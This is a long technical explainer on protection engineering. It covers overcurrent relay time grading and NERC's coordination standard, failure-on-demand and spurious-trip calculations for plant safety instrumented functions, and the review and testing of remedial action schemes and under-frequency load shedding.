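The upstream relay must wait long enough for the downstream breaker to open. Relay Protection Academy's *Module 09 of 25*, from an online course, builds this margin from the breaker's opening time, errors in the relays and current transformers, any overshoot in the relay's timing, and a safety allowance. It gives 0.3 seconds as typical for modern relays with fast breakers, which falls within ENTSO-E's range of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for digital relays. The upstream relay should therefore take 0.60 seconds. At 5 times pickup with a TMS of 1, the curve gives 4.28 seconds, so the setting must be:

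TMS = 0.60 / 4.28 = 0.14

Suppose someone enters 0.05 instead. The upstream relay then trips after 0.05 × 4.28 = 0.21 seconds, before the downstream relay has acted, and the healthy branches lose power along with the faulty one. The upstream relay has operated correctly for its setting, so testing it against the wrong value would reveal no problem.

| Fault current | Downstream, TMS 0.1 | Upstream, TMS 0.14 | Upstream, TMS 0.05 |
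|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 A | 0.30 s | 0.60 s | 0.21 s |
| 2,000 A | 0.43 s | 1.06 s | 0.38 s |
| 1,000 A | 0.76 s | 4.38 s | 1.57 s |

With the wrong setting, the relays still trip in the right order for a 1,000-ampere fault. The mistake could therefore go unnoticed through several minor faults and black out the healthy branches only when a severe one occurs. A multiplier of zero would be worse, because on the relay in ManualsLib's *Settings* it removes the delay for every current above pickup.

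Incorrect settings caused 41 per cent of the misoperations recorded in WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). NERC requires owners to review new settings before using them, and accepts a check by a colleague, an automated checking program or the owner's own procedure.

Grading relays by time also introduces a delay that careful checking can't remove. In a chain of four relays with margins of 0.3 seconds, the relay closest to the substation must wait for the other three, so it is 0.9 seconds slower than the last one for the same fault. Faults close to the substation usually draw the most current. The inverse curve offsets part of the delay by speeding up the trip for large currents, but a high-voltage grid often can't tolerate even the remainder. According to ENTSO-E, faults there must usually be cleared in less than 150 milliseconds, so operators use distance and differential relays on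 those lines.

### Undoing a trip

Many faults on overhead lines last only a moment. Lightning may start an arc across an insulator, and once the breaker cuts off the current, the arc dies and the air insulates again. An automatic recloser waits briefly, then closes the breaker again. If the fault is gone, the line returns to service without anyone having to inspect it or authorize the switching. If the fault remains, the relay trips the breaker again, as happened in Virginia.

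An engineer can set a relay to reach further along the line if its trips can be quickly undone. According to ABB's *Distance Protection*, zone 1 may cover the entire line when the scheme includes automatic reclosing. The relay will then sometimes trip for a fault just beyond the line's end, but the recloser can restore the line a moment later. Because most of these extra trips will be brief, the engineer accepts some loss of security to clear faults near the end of the line faster.

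Reclosing onto a permanent fault subjects the equipment to the full fault current again, so operators normally suspend reclosing for faults in cables, transformers, busbars and generators. If a circuit combines overhead line and cable, the scheme may reclose if it detects that the fault is on the overhead part. Some operators treat the whole circuit as overhead line if the cable is short, for instance under a kilometre. At lower voltages, they may also exclude lines through crowded areas from reclosing, because a machine could be touching the conductor.

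After a three-phase fault, ENTSO-E allows reclosing only if the operator has first made sure that it won't endanger grid stability. Before closing the breaker, the equipment may compare the voltages on its two sides. If they differ too much in size, frequency or timing, the equipment keeps the breaker open, because joining two parts of a grid that are out of step can cause a severe disturbance.

### Why settings expire

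A correct relay setting can become wrong when the grid changes. New generators and lines can increase the current that flows into a fault, while closing a power station can reduce it. If new power sources raised the fault current in the overcurrent example from 4,000 to 8,000 amperes, both relays would trip sooner. But the gap between their trip times would shrink from 0.30 to 0.19 seconds, less than ENTSO-E's usual minimum.

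Engineers look for such problems in a coordination study. They can't test a working grid by causing short circuits all over it, so they rely on analysis, as Electrical Engineering Portal explains. ENTSO-E recommends simulating thousands of faults over a wide area, under peak and off-peak conditions, with some lines out of service and failed communication links. The study should also show what happens if a relay acts wrongly. Its results depend on how closely the model matches the real grid.

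In North America, NERC's standard PRC-027, *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*, requires owners to keep relay coordination up to date. An owner may carry out a coordination study at least every six calendar years, or compare the present fault current with a recorded baseline equally often and carry out a study only if the current has changed by 15 per cent or more. It may also use one method for some equipment and the other for the rest.

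NERC gives the example of a baseline fault current of 10,000 amperes. If a check in 2024 finds 11,250, an increase of 12.5 per cent, the owner need not carry out a study. The baseline stays at 10,000 so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. If a later check finds 11,500, an increase of 15 per cent, the owner must complete a study by the end of 2030. NERC chose 15 per cent because the margins that engineers generally use can absorb smaller changes. The overcurrent example is consistent with this, since a 15 per cent rise in fault current reduces the 0.30-second gap only to 0.27 seconds.

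The rule covers overcurrent relays that must coordinate with others, and distance relays whose reach depends on current from other sources or on the influence of a parallel line. It exempts differential relays, which respond only to faults between their own sensors and do not need their timing coordinated with other relays. Any slower backup function in the same protection system must still be coordinated.

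Utilities and regulators disagreed about how much checking to require. FERC had pointed out that an owner could record its current fault levels as a baseline without ever having shown that its relays were coordinated, and had proposed to require an initial study. NERC objected to the expense and said, without a count, that the overwhelming majority of owners had very probably done such studies already. FERC dropped its proposal in *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults* (2018), the order that approved the standard. One utility considered six years between checks too short, while ReliabilityFirst had recommended two.

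Where one owner's lines meet another's, PRC-027 requires an owner to send proposed setting changes to its neighbour, which must either identify any coordination problems or confirm that it found none. Before applying the settings, the owner must verify that any problem has been dealt with, though NERC allows the two owners to leave some problems in place if both judge that acceptable.

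## Building a plant shutdown that works on demand and rarely misfires

A correct trip limit gives no protection if the sensor has frozen or the valve has seized. Shutdown equipment may stand idle for years, so a fault can stay hidden until an emergency. Designers therefore keep this equipment separate from ordinary plant control and design it to trip when it loses power. They often install extra devices too, and the plant trips when a set number of them signal for it. For each arrangement, designers can estimate how often the trip will fail when needed and how often it will shut the plant down unnecessarily.

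### From sensor to valve

Engineers call a single trip, together with the equipment that carries it out, a safety instrumented function. On the reaction vessel described earlier, a sensor called a pressure transmitter sends its reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. The logic solver, usually a computer built for safety duty, compares the reading with the trip limit. When the pressure passes the limit, the logic solver cuts the current to a small solenoid valve. The solenoid valve then releases the compressed air that was holding the feed valve open, and a spring pushes the feed valve shut.

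A shutdown valve that moves can still fail if it closes too slowly, because its travel uses up part of the process safety time. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. Among 1,065 shutdown valves, they found 266 dangerous failures that automatic checks had not revealed. In 153 cases the valve closed too slowly, in 100 it failed to close (or, in a few cases, to open), and in 13 it leaked when shut.

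### Keeping the trip apart from plant control

The basic process control system runs the plant from day to day. On the reaction vessel, it might adjust the feed every few seconds to hold the pressure steady. Letting the trip use the same pressure transmitter could save money, but then one fault could both cause the emergency and disable the protection against it, as with the alarm that shared a sensor.

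IEC 61511 allows the control system and the trip to share equipment only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Designers have to consider the whole function, including the wiring and the valve as well as the computer. Separating the two systems lets staff change the control program without touching the trip, makes it harder for an intruder in the control system to alter the trip, and gives assessors less to examine.

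Separate systems can still share weaknesses. Hauge and colleagues point out that such systems may use the same technology, operate in the same environment and depend on the same maintenance procedures.

### Tripping on loss of power

The solenoid valve on the reaction vessel needs current to keep the plant running. If a wire breaks or the power supply fails, the feed valve closes just as it would in an emergency. Engineers call this design de-energize-to-trip. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, describes it as a way of turning dangerous failures into safe ones. The logic solver can also trip the plant when a transmitter wire breaks, because the lowest valid reading is 4 milliamperes and a current of zero indicates a broken wire.

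Relay protection on the grid usually works the other way, tripping a breaker by sending current from the substation's battery through a coil. If breakers opened whenever that supply failed, a dead battery would disconnect every line at the substation, even if none had a fault. Unlike most plants, a grid usually has no safe state to fall back on. But a relay without power can't trip a breaker, which is one reason operators install duplicate batteries and trip coils.

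Some plant functions also need power to act. A fire-water system could damage equipment if it released water at every power cut, so designers often make it energize-to-trip. IEC 61511 then requires them to monitor the circuit and provide backup power.

De-energizing a valve is safe only if the valve then moves the right way with enough force to finish. Hauge and colleagues found eleven valves that open on loss of power installed where they had to close. On another installation, ten valves on the pipes that bring oil and gas up from the seabed closed properly at normal pressure but not at the low pressure at which they were meant to trip. A gasket had oxidized and a spring was defective.

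### How often one device fails when needed

The standard calculation concerns dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next proof test, a periodic test meant to reveal them. Let λ be the rate of these failures per hour and τ the number of hours between tests. If the device worked at the last test, the chance that it has failed t hours later is about λt, as long as this number is small. The chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. An emergency could come at any point in between, so the probability of failure on demand is the average:

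PFD = λτ / 2

If a device fails once in a million hours and is tested yearly, λτ is 0.000001 × 8,760 = 0.00876, and the PFD is half that, or 0.0044. The device would miss about one emergency in 230.

Failures that the device detects in itself add little to the PFD if someone repairs them promptly. Lundteigen calculates that for a sensor with three times as many detected failures as hidden ones, the detected failures raise the PFD from 0.00438 to 0.00441 if each is repaired within 8 hours. The effect is larger where repairs take weeks or months, as they can on the seabed. The formula also assumes that each proof test finds every hidden fault, which real tests often don't.

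When the operator had only 40 seconds to respond, the reaction vessel needed a trip with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005 or less. A single sensor would account for nearly nine-tenths of that limit, leaving little for the logic solver and valve. The trip fails if any one part fails, so their PFDs roughly add up.

### Two sensors, or three

Suppose the designer fits two sensors and lets either one trip the plant. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting, or 1oo2. It misses an emergency only if both sensors have failed, and if they fail independently the chance of that after t hours is (λt)². The average of t² between tests is τ²/3, so:

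PFD = (λτ)² / 3 = 0.000026

Squaring the single sensor's PFD would give 0.000019, which is too low because the sensors were last tested together, so both are most likely to be in a failed state late in the same interval. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, expresses the correction as a factor of 4/3.

In two-out-of-three voting, or 2oo3, the plant trips when at least two of three sensors call for it. The function therefore fails if any two have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the chance after t hours is about 3(λt)², and the average is:

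PFD = (λτ)² = 0.000077

These figures are too good, because sensors don't always fail independently. One technician may miscalibrate all of them on the same afternoon, or the same deposit may block all their pipes. In the usual model of common-cause failure, a fraction β of each sensor's failures strikes all the sensors together. The shared failures behave like those of a single device, with a PFD of βλτ/2, and the rest remain independent at the lower rate (1 − β)λ. With both kinds included, the formulas are:

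1oo2: PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

2oo3: PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ / 2

| Design, with β = 5% | Independent failures | Common cause | Total PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.00438 | – | 0.0044 |
| 1oo2 | 0.000023 | 0.000219 | 0.00024 |
| 2oo3 | 0.000069 | 0.000219 | 0.00029 |
| 1oo3 | 0.0000001 | 0.000219 | 0.00022 |

Lundteigen gets the same totals. About nine-tenths of the 1oo2 PFD comes from common-cause failures. Adding a third identical sensor and letting any one of the three trip the plant would lower the PFD only from 0.00024 to 0.00022. If the sensors were independent, the third would lower it about 150-fold. To improve the PFD substantially, a designer has to reduce the shared causes of failure, for example by using a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

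The usual model may understate the value of a third sensor because it assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them. The PDS method, from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, multiplies the common-cause term by 0.5 for 1oo3 and by 2 for 2oo3. These factors correspond to assuming that half the causes that disable any given pair of sensors also disable the third. A shared cause defeats a 1oo3 arrangement only if it disables all three sensors, which gives the factor of 0.5. It defeats a 2oo3 arrangement if it disables all three or just one of the three possible pairs, which gives 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. The resulting PFD is about 0.00011 for 1oo3 and 0.00051 for 2oo3, while 1oo2 stays at 0.00024. Moving from 1oo2 to 1oo3 would therefore halve the risk of a missed trip, a much smaller reduction than independent sensors would achieve.

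### How much failure is shared

The value of β affects the result more than the choice between these models. Hauge and colleagues compared their field records with the values that SINTEF's 2013 handbook recommended to designers:

| Equipment | β in the 2013 handbook | β suggested from field data |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure relief valves | 5% | 11% |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% |
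| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |

With the share of failures that affect both sensors at once (β) at 15 per cent, the probability that a one-out-of-two (1oo2) sensor pair fails on demand rises from 0.00024 to 0.00068. Earlier calculations for such systems may therefore have understated this probability by a factor of nearly three.

The new values involve judgement. Three ways of estimating β from the same valve records gave 10, 16 and 24 per cent, and estimates for individual installations ranged from 5 to 40 per cent. Estimates for fire dampers ranged from 36 to 52 per cent, but the study recommended 20 per cent. Shared failures are so rare that one bad batch of equipment can account for most of those recorded. Poorly designed hydraulic connections once made 19 valves close too slowly.

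Designers without field data can estimate β from a checklist. Lundteigen reproduces one from a machinery standard, which gives points for measures such as routing cables separately, using different technologies and training designers to recognize shared causes. In one example, a score of 77 out of 100 gives a β of 2 per cent. Even the worst possible score gives only 10 per cent, which is lower than every field value in the table above. Factory machines may differ from offshore valves, but a good score shows only that the designer took precautions. Many of the recorded failures came from design and maintenance mistakes that those precautions should have prevented.

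### The cost of a needless trip

Sensors can also fail by signaling a trip when nothing is wrong. Teaching notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguish a spurious operation of one device from a spurious trip of the whole safety function. Voting determines how often a spurious operation leads to a spurious trip.

Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in a million hours. A single sensor then trips the plant needlessly at that rate, λₛ. In a 1oo2 arrangement either sensor can cause a needless trip, so the rate nearly doubles. It falls slightly short of double because a shared fault that affects both sensors causes only one trip:

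Spurious trip rate for 1oo2 = (2 − β)λₛ

In a 2oo3 arrangement, one false signal does nothing except alert the maintenance staff. The three sensors together produce such a signal at a rate of 3λₛ. A needless trip follows if one of the other two also gives a false signal before the repair is finished. If the repair takes r hours, the chance of that is 2λₛr. Multiplying the two and adding the shared failures gives:

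Spurious trip rate for 2oo3 = 6((1 − β)λₛ)²r + βλₛ

The table assumes an 8-hour repair and the same β of 5 per cent, although false signals may have a different β from dangerous failures. Hauge and colleagues note that a facility often has several hundred safety functions, so the last column shows the effect on a plant with 300.

| Design | PFD | Needless trips a year, one function | Needless trips a year, 300 functions |
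|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 | 0.0088 | 2.6 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00024 | 0.017 | 5.1 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00029 | 0.00044 | 0.13 |

With 1oo2 sensors throughout, the plant would trip needlessly about five times a year. With 2oo3, it would trip needlessly about once every eight years, and its PFD would be only slightly higher. Even if the common-cause term doubles, as in the PDS method, 2oo3 causes about one-twentieth as many needless trips as 1oo2. This is why plants often pay for a third sensor. Requiring both of two sensors to agree would also prevent most needless trips, but the PFD would be roughly twice that of a single sensor, because a failure in either one could block a real trip.

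Voting among valves is harder, because each valve is a large piece of equipment in the pipe. Designers often put two in series, so that either can stop the flow, and accept the extra needless closures. Lundteigen calculates the PFD of a function with 2oo3 sensors like those above, one logic solver that fails once in ten million hours, and two such valves, each failing three times in a million hours. With β at 5 per cent for the sensors and 10 per cent for the valves, the PFD is 0.0022, which would meet the reaction vessel's limit of 0.005. With one sensor and one valve, it would be 0.018, more than three times the limit. The valves account for about two-thirds of the 0.0022, so a better sensor would reduce it only slightly.

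### What equipment does in service

These results depend on failure rates from real plants. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives rates based mainly on Norwegian oil and gas facilities. Its records for equipment above the sea surface cover more than three billion operating hours, and experts manually reviewed about thirty thousand maintenance notifications and work orders.

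| Transmitter | Hidden dangerous failures per million hours | Safe failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Pressure | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Flow | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Level | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Safe failures include false trip signals, so the last column is a rough guide to how often a single sensor would cause a needless trip. At 4.2 safe failures per million hours, one level transmitter would have one about every 27 years. The figures cover only individual devices. How often a whole plant shuts down also depends on voting and on faults in power supplies, logic and valves.

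The rate of hidden dangerous failures in level transmitters ranged from 1.1 to 7.2 per million hours between facilities, though the highest figure rests on only two failures. Transmitters that use a float-like displacer had a rate of 0.7, while those that infer the level from a pressure difference had a rate of 3.2. The second type relies on an assumed liquid density, so it can give a wrong reading when the density changes, even if no part has broken. SINTEF's rate for level transmitters has nearly doubled since its 2013 edition, partly because more data revealed such problems.

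Valves fail more often. Hauge and colleagues counted 279 hidden dangerous failures in 25.2 million valve-hours, about 11 per million hours, which is nearly four times the rate in Lundteigen's example. With that rate and their β of 12 per cent, the pair of valves alone would have a PFD of about 0.008, well above the reaction vessel's limit. Testing the valves every six months would bring the whole function's PFD back to about 0.0042. The raw count may overstate the failure rate because it includes every valve in the large shared failures. Ottermo and colleagues removed some shared and repeated failures from their level-transmitter data, and their rate is less than half the rate implied by the 2015 counts.

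Manufacturers' figures are usually lower than either. Lundteigen explains that they leave out mistakes in installation, operation and maintenance, which probably cause most failures in service. Ottermo and colleagues include these mistakes in their rates because some are inevitable.

Oil companies also pool reliability data through the OREDA project, which published the sixth edition of its handbook in 2015. SINTEF drew on it for some subsea equipment. *APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026) describes a project to exchange operational failure data in a common digital format and use it to update SINTEF's handbook. Field data for logic solvers remain scarce, however, and the 2021 rates rely heavily on expert judgement and manufacturers' information.

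### Why software needs different rules

A logic solver's circuits can wear out, but its program fails because someone made a mistake in writing it or in specifying what it should do, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions recur. The standards call this a systematic failure. Voting among identical copies doesn't protect against it, because all the copies contain the same mistake.

Having several teams write the program independently is not enough either. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students wrote 27 programs from one specification. Across a million test cases, different programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

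IEC 61511 tries to prevent mistakes partly by limiting what a programmer can write. It distinguishes three kinds of language:

- A fixed programming language only lets the user enter values, such as the range of a transmitter.
- A limited variability language lets the user connect ready-made functions, such as a comparison, a vote or a time delay.
- A full variability language, such as C, lets the programmer write almost anything.

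Most trip programs use a limited variability language. For the pressure trip, the program needs three comparisons, one vote and one output. The comparisons have eight possible combinations of results, and a reviewer can check that the program trips in the four where at least two sensors indicate a trip. Once approved, the logic stays fixed until someone changes it through a controlled procedure.

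Anyone who writes a safety program in a full variability language must follow the software part of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511. That part lists development methods, such as structured design, automated code analysis and a restricted subset of the language. It recommends more of them, and more strongly, as the safety integrity level rises. The coding rules discourage features that make a program's behaviour hard to predict, such as allocating memory while it runs. A developer who omits a highly recommended method must justify omitting it.

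The guidelines to IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) also use a set order of work called the V-model. Developers work down from the requirements through the design to the code, then back up through a series of tests. Each test compares the program with the specification written at the same level.

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, objects to assigning failure probabilities to software at all. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she argues that software is a design with no physical parts to fail at random, and that in most accidents involving software, the program did what its specification required but the specification was wrong. For example, if the specification didn't say that the pressure trip must also close a second feed line, the program would leave that line open in every emergency yet pass every test against its specification. A low failure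 probability would show only that the program reliably follows its specification, even though the specification is unsafe.

Some reliability researchers reply that emergencies present a program with unpredictable inputs, so it still makes sense to speak of the chance that the next one will expose a mistake. Testers can estimate this chance, but they need about 3,000 realistic demands in a row without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and about 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The tests must also represent the emergencies that will occur. Testers can't easily include a situation that nobody foresaw, so Leveson's objection still applies to the cases that worry her most.

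The standards largely avoid the dispute by not requiring a failure probability for software. The PFD calculation covers random hardware failures, while the safety integrity level determines how strictly developers must specify, write and check the program. This approach fits Leveson's point that software doesn't fail the way a worn valve does. But each step up in level requires a tenfold lower PFD for hardware and more demanding methods for software, and IEC 61508 offers no measurements to show that those methods make a program ten times less likely to fail.

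## Approving schemes that act across a whole grid

A remedial action scheme may disconnect a working power station, or customers whose own supply has no fault, to keep the rest of the grid running, whereas a relay or a plant trip acts on the equipment in danger. A mistake in such a scheme can harm companies that neither own it nor know how it works. In North America, an owner therefore needs an outside reviewer's approval before putting a scheme into service.

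### What a scheme adds to a relay

European engineers often call these schemes system integrity protection schemes, a broader term that also covers some simpler devices. *Nordic perspective on System Integrity Protection Schemes in relation to capacity allocation* (2025) distinguishes them from ordinary protection by their purpose, which is to keep the whole grid secure rather than prevent damage to equipment. According to NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013), utilities install them to meet planning standards, to cover temporary arrangements during construction, or to act when operators could not respond quickly enough.

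Suppose two lines, each rated at 1,000 megawatts, carry 1,600 megawatts from a group of power stations to a city. If one line fails, its relays clear the fault, but the power it carried shifts to the other line, which then carries 60 per cent more than its rating. The relays are not designed to act on the power stations.

A remedial action scheme measures the total flow and arms when it exceeds 1,000 megawatts. Below that level, either line can carry everything alone. If a line fails while the scheme is armed, the scheme trips enough generation to bring the other line back to its rating:

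1,600 − 1,000 = 600 megawatts

The city still needs that power, so generators elsewhere must replace it from their reserves.

| | Generation lost | Flow on the lines still in service |
|---|---|---|
| One line fails and the scheme works | 600 MW | 1,000 MW on one line |
| The scheme acts needlessly | 600 MW | 500 MW on each of two lines |
| One line fails and the scheme does nothing | None at first | 1,600 MW on one line |
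| The overloaded line then trips too | 1,600 MW | None |

If the scheme operates needlessly, the two lines have capacity to spare, but the grid loses 600 megawatts. A large grid can usually cover that loss from its reserves, while a small one may have to disconnect customers. If the scheme fails when it is needed, operators may have a few minutes to reduce generation by hand before the second line overheats.

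Arming a scheme only at high flows makes it less likely to operate needlessly. If it is armed only when the flow exceeds 1,000 megawatts, and that happens for 2,000 hours a year, a false signal at a random moment has less than a one-in-four chance of arriving while the scheme is armed.

Engineers disagree about which mistake deserves more attention. *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics* (Malmer, Samuelsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the consultancy DNV and some earlier researchers consider a failure to operate generally worse, which favours dependability. In their guidance, NERC and WECC ask for security in the devices that detect the emergency. In the example, a failure could lead to the loss of 1,600 megawatts and a needless trip to the loss of only 600, but a needless trip can happen in any hour when the scheme is armed, while a failure matters only when a line is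 lost. If the scheme misfired once in 20 years and failed to act once in 200 years, needless trips would cause a greater loss of generation on average. The average is a poor guide, though, if the grid can absorb a sudden loss of 600 megawatts but not one of 1,600.

### The reviewer

For years North America had no enforceable rule for approving these schemes. In 2007 FERC declined to approve NERC's proposed standards because they left each region to write its own review procedure later. NERC replaced them with PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, which has nine requirements.

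| Requirement | Who acts | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Owner | Submit data on the scheme | Before it enters service, changes function or retires |
| R2 | Reliability coordinator | Review it and reply in writing | Four months, or as agreed |
| R3 | Owner | Resolve every reliability issue and obtain approval | Before the new scheme, change or retirement takes effect |
| R4 | Planning coordinator | Evaluate the scheme again | At least every five full calendar years |
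| R5 | Owner | Analyse each operation and each failure to operate | 120 days, or as agreed |
| R6 | Owner | Submit a plan to correct any deficiency | Six months |
| R7 | Owner | Carry out the plan | Dates set in the plan |
| R8 | Owner | Test how the scheme functions | Every 6 years, or 12 for limited impact |
| R9 | Reliability coordinator | Update a database of schemes | Every 12 months |

For the two-line scheme, the owner would submit maps and wiring diagrams, the events that trigger it, the arming level and the amount of generation it trips. The owner would also supply studies, with their dates, showing that the action works, and describe the sensors, batteries, communication links and logic. The owner must also show that the scheme will not interfere with other schemes or ordinary relays.

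The reliability coordinator, which oversees grid operation across a wide region, then reviews the scheme. NERC chose it because it has the broadest view of the grid and is less likely than the owner or local planners to have a business interest in the result. An owner may want a scheme for economic reasons and overlook the risk to its neighbours. The coordinator may call in other specialists, but it alone makes the decision. It deals mainly with present operations and may not know what utilities plan to build, so the owner must supply those plans.

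Regional bodies such as WECC used to review the schemes. *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, by the utility engineers Henneberg and Erwin, explains that FERC saw a potential conflict of interest because the same bodies also audited utilities and enforced the standards.

Changes to a scheme's triggers, actions, logic or redundancy need a new review, but a change to a threshold alone does not. In NERC's example, an owner lowers an arming level from 500 to 450 megawatts without new approval. This spares the coordinator many small reviews, but it also means the owner of the two-line scheme could mistakenly raise its arming level to 1,200 megawatts without prior approval, leaving a flow of 1,150 megawatts unprotected.

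### Surviving the scheme's own mistakes

PRC-012-2 requires studies of what happens when part of the scheme malfunctions. One study assumes that a single faulty component makes the scheme act when it isn't needed. In that case, the grid must remain stable, outages must not cascade, equipment must stay within its ratings, and voltages must stay within limits during and after the disturbance. For the two-line scheme, engineers would simulate the sudden loss of 600 megawatts with both lines in service.

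If the grid would not survive a false trip, the designer can make the scheme harder to trigger. With two-out-of-three voting, no single faulty sensor can cause a trip, so the simulation need not include a trip caused that way. The test still leaves out two components failing together, even though shared causes produce such failures in plant equipment.

Another study covers the case where a line has failed and one component of the scheme doesn't work. The grid must still meet the performance requirements for the loss of that line. Suppose the 600 megawatts come from three generators of 200 megawatts each. If one generator's breaker fails to open, the scheme trips only 400 megawatts and leaves 1,200 on a line rated for 1,000.

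The designer could duplicate the equipment or arm a fourth generator. If one of the four fails to trip, the scheme will still remove 600 megawatts. NERC accepts this method, called over-arming, if tripping the full amount does no other harm. But normally all four generators will trip, and the grid will lose 200 megawatts more than necessary. The study of needless operation must also assume a loss of 800 megawatts instead of 600.

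Some schemes guard against events so extreme that the planning standard sets no performance requirements for them. Such a scheme doesn't have to work if a component fails, because the grid would be allowed to perform badly without it. It must still pass the test for needless operation, since protection against a very rare disaster should not create a more likely one. Henneberg and Erwin note that this encourages designers to use voting rather than simple duplication.

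### Schemes with limited impact

A scheme is exempt from both component tests if the reliability coordinator designates it "limited impact". To qualify, it must be unable to cause or contribute to cascading outages, instability, voltage collapse or an uncontrolled break-up of the grid, whether it acts needlessly or fails to act. A scheme that disconnects a small power station to relieve one local line might qualify. NERC reasons that requiring such schemes to pass the tests would make them more complex with little benefit to the grid.

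The lighter class was a late addition. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2015), an early draft, did not include it and required a functional test of every scheme every six years. The draft also set the interval between evaluations at 60 calendar months, which the final text changed to five full calendar years.

Schemes that WECC had already classed as local passed into the new category automatically. WECC classed a scheme as local only if its failure would cause the loss of less than 300 megawatts of customer load and less than 1,000 megawatts of generation. The two-line scheme would not have qualified if its failure could cause the loss of 1,600 megawatts. An engineering task force reported in *Mitigation and Prevention of Cascading Outages* (Vaiman, Hines and colleagues, 2013) that 62 per cent of WECC's schemes were local, so the exemption could cover most schemes in the western grid.

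FERC asked whether the exemption would weaken utilities' other duties. NERC replied that limited-impact schemes must still satisfy the separate planning standard, under which planners assume that every scheme operates correctly. For exempt schemes, planners make that assumption without a component-failure test to support it. The safeguard is the finding that a failure would stay local, which the planning coordinator must confirm at each five-year evaluation.

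### Keeping the approval valid

Like a relay setting, an approved scheme can become wrong when the grid changes. If a utility built a third 1,000-megawatt line to the city, the loss of one line would leave two that could carry the full 1,600 megawatts, but the original scheme would still trip 600 megawatts needlessly. Something similar happened during the 2011 blackout in San Diego. A neighbouring utility's scheme acted as designed to protect a transformer on what had once been the utility's only connection to the city's grid. Vaiman and colleagues report that the utility had since gained a second connection but had not updated the scheme.

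The five-year evaluation repeats the studies on a current model of the grid. The owner checks the equipment separately, through functional tests. Testers supply known inputs and confirm that the scheme takes the right action in the expected time. They may test it in segments, because tripping real generators is often impractical. If the scheme operates correctly in an emergency, the owner may count that as a test of the segments involved. Some regions had previously required tests every year or two. NERC describes its longer intervals as a balance between the cost of testing and the risk of hidden failures.

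After a scheme operates, its owner must determine whether the conditions called for it to act, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it caused any other harm. A scheme can respond as designed and still not solve the problem if its design no longer suits the grid. The reliability coordinator receives the results only if the owner finds a deficiency. Until the owner corrects it, operators may restrict the grid, for example by limiting the flow on the two lines to 1,000 megawatts. The lost capacity gives the owner a reason to finish the repair quickly.

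Owners can still miss some warnings. Henneberg and Erwin explain that if one of two duplicate schemes fails and the other works, the event doesn't count as an incorrect operation, although the owner must still analyse it. An arming error counts as an operation or a failure to operate only if conditions also call for the scheme to act. Otherwise, R5 doesn't require the owner to analyse the error, though it could reveal a weakness before that weakness causes harm.

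### Shedding customers in steps

Under-frequency load shedding is a simpler scheme of the same kind. When generation falls short of demand, the generators slow down and the frequency drops across the whole grid. Relays at many substations measure the frequency, and each disconnects a group of customers when the reading falls below a fixed threshold. The thresholds are staggered so that the relays shed no more demand than necessary.

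Take a grid that normally runs at 50 hertz, with 40,000 megawatts of demand and a shortfall of 3,500 that its reserves cannot cover. In this invented example, each step sheds 5 per cent of the original demand:

| Threshold | Demand shed at this step | Shortfall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 49.0 Hz | 2,000 MW | 1,500 MW |
| 48.8 Hz | 2,000 MW | None, with 500 MW to spare |
| 48.6 Hz | Not reached | – |

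After the first step the frequency falls more slowly, and after the second it begins to recover. If all three groups disconnected at 49.0 hertz, the grid would have a surplus of 2,500 megawatts, which could push the frequency too high.

The two-line scheme acts when a line is lost, and covers only the losses on its list. Load shedding is triggered by a measured fall in frequency, so it works regardless of which power station failed or why. Each relay can also act on its own reading without a communication link. But the relays can't act until the frequency has fallen, so utilities treat load shedding as a last resort. NERC covers it in separate standards and excludes it from the definition of a remedial action scheme, while Malmer and colleagues include it in the wider family. All seven Nordic grid operators in their comparison take part in it.

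The steps may not shed the amount of demand that planners expect. In Britain in 2008, two large generators tripped within two minutes. Their loss alone exceeded the largest that planners considered credible, and more generation was then lost. Load shedding stopped the fall in frequency at 48.795 hertz, although according to Vaiman and colleagues the relays shed only 1.5 per cent of demand instead of the expected 6.5 per cent, because their accuracy was limited. Operators had the customers reconnected within 20 to 40 minutes. In Chile in 2025, load shedding was not enough to prevent a blackout.

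### Evidence from operating experience

Engineering associations have twice surveyed utilities around the world about their schemes. *Industry experience with special protection schemes* (Anderson and LeReverend, 1996) reports a joint survey by IEEE and CIGRE, two international bodies of electrical engineers, that covered the design, reliability, cost and operating record of more than 100 schemes. IEEE's relaying committee began a new survey in 2004, and *IEEE PSRC Report on Global Industry Experiences With System Integrity Protection Schemes* (Madani, Novosel and colleagues, 2010) summarizes the responses.

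In the newer survey, companies reported the purpose and operating experience of each scheme separately. But each company answered the engineering and design questions only once, describing its most common practice, as Madani, Novosel and colleagues explain in *Application Considerations in System Integrity Protection Schemes*. Those answers can't show whether a particular scheme failed because of its design.

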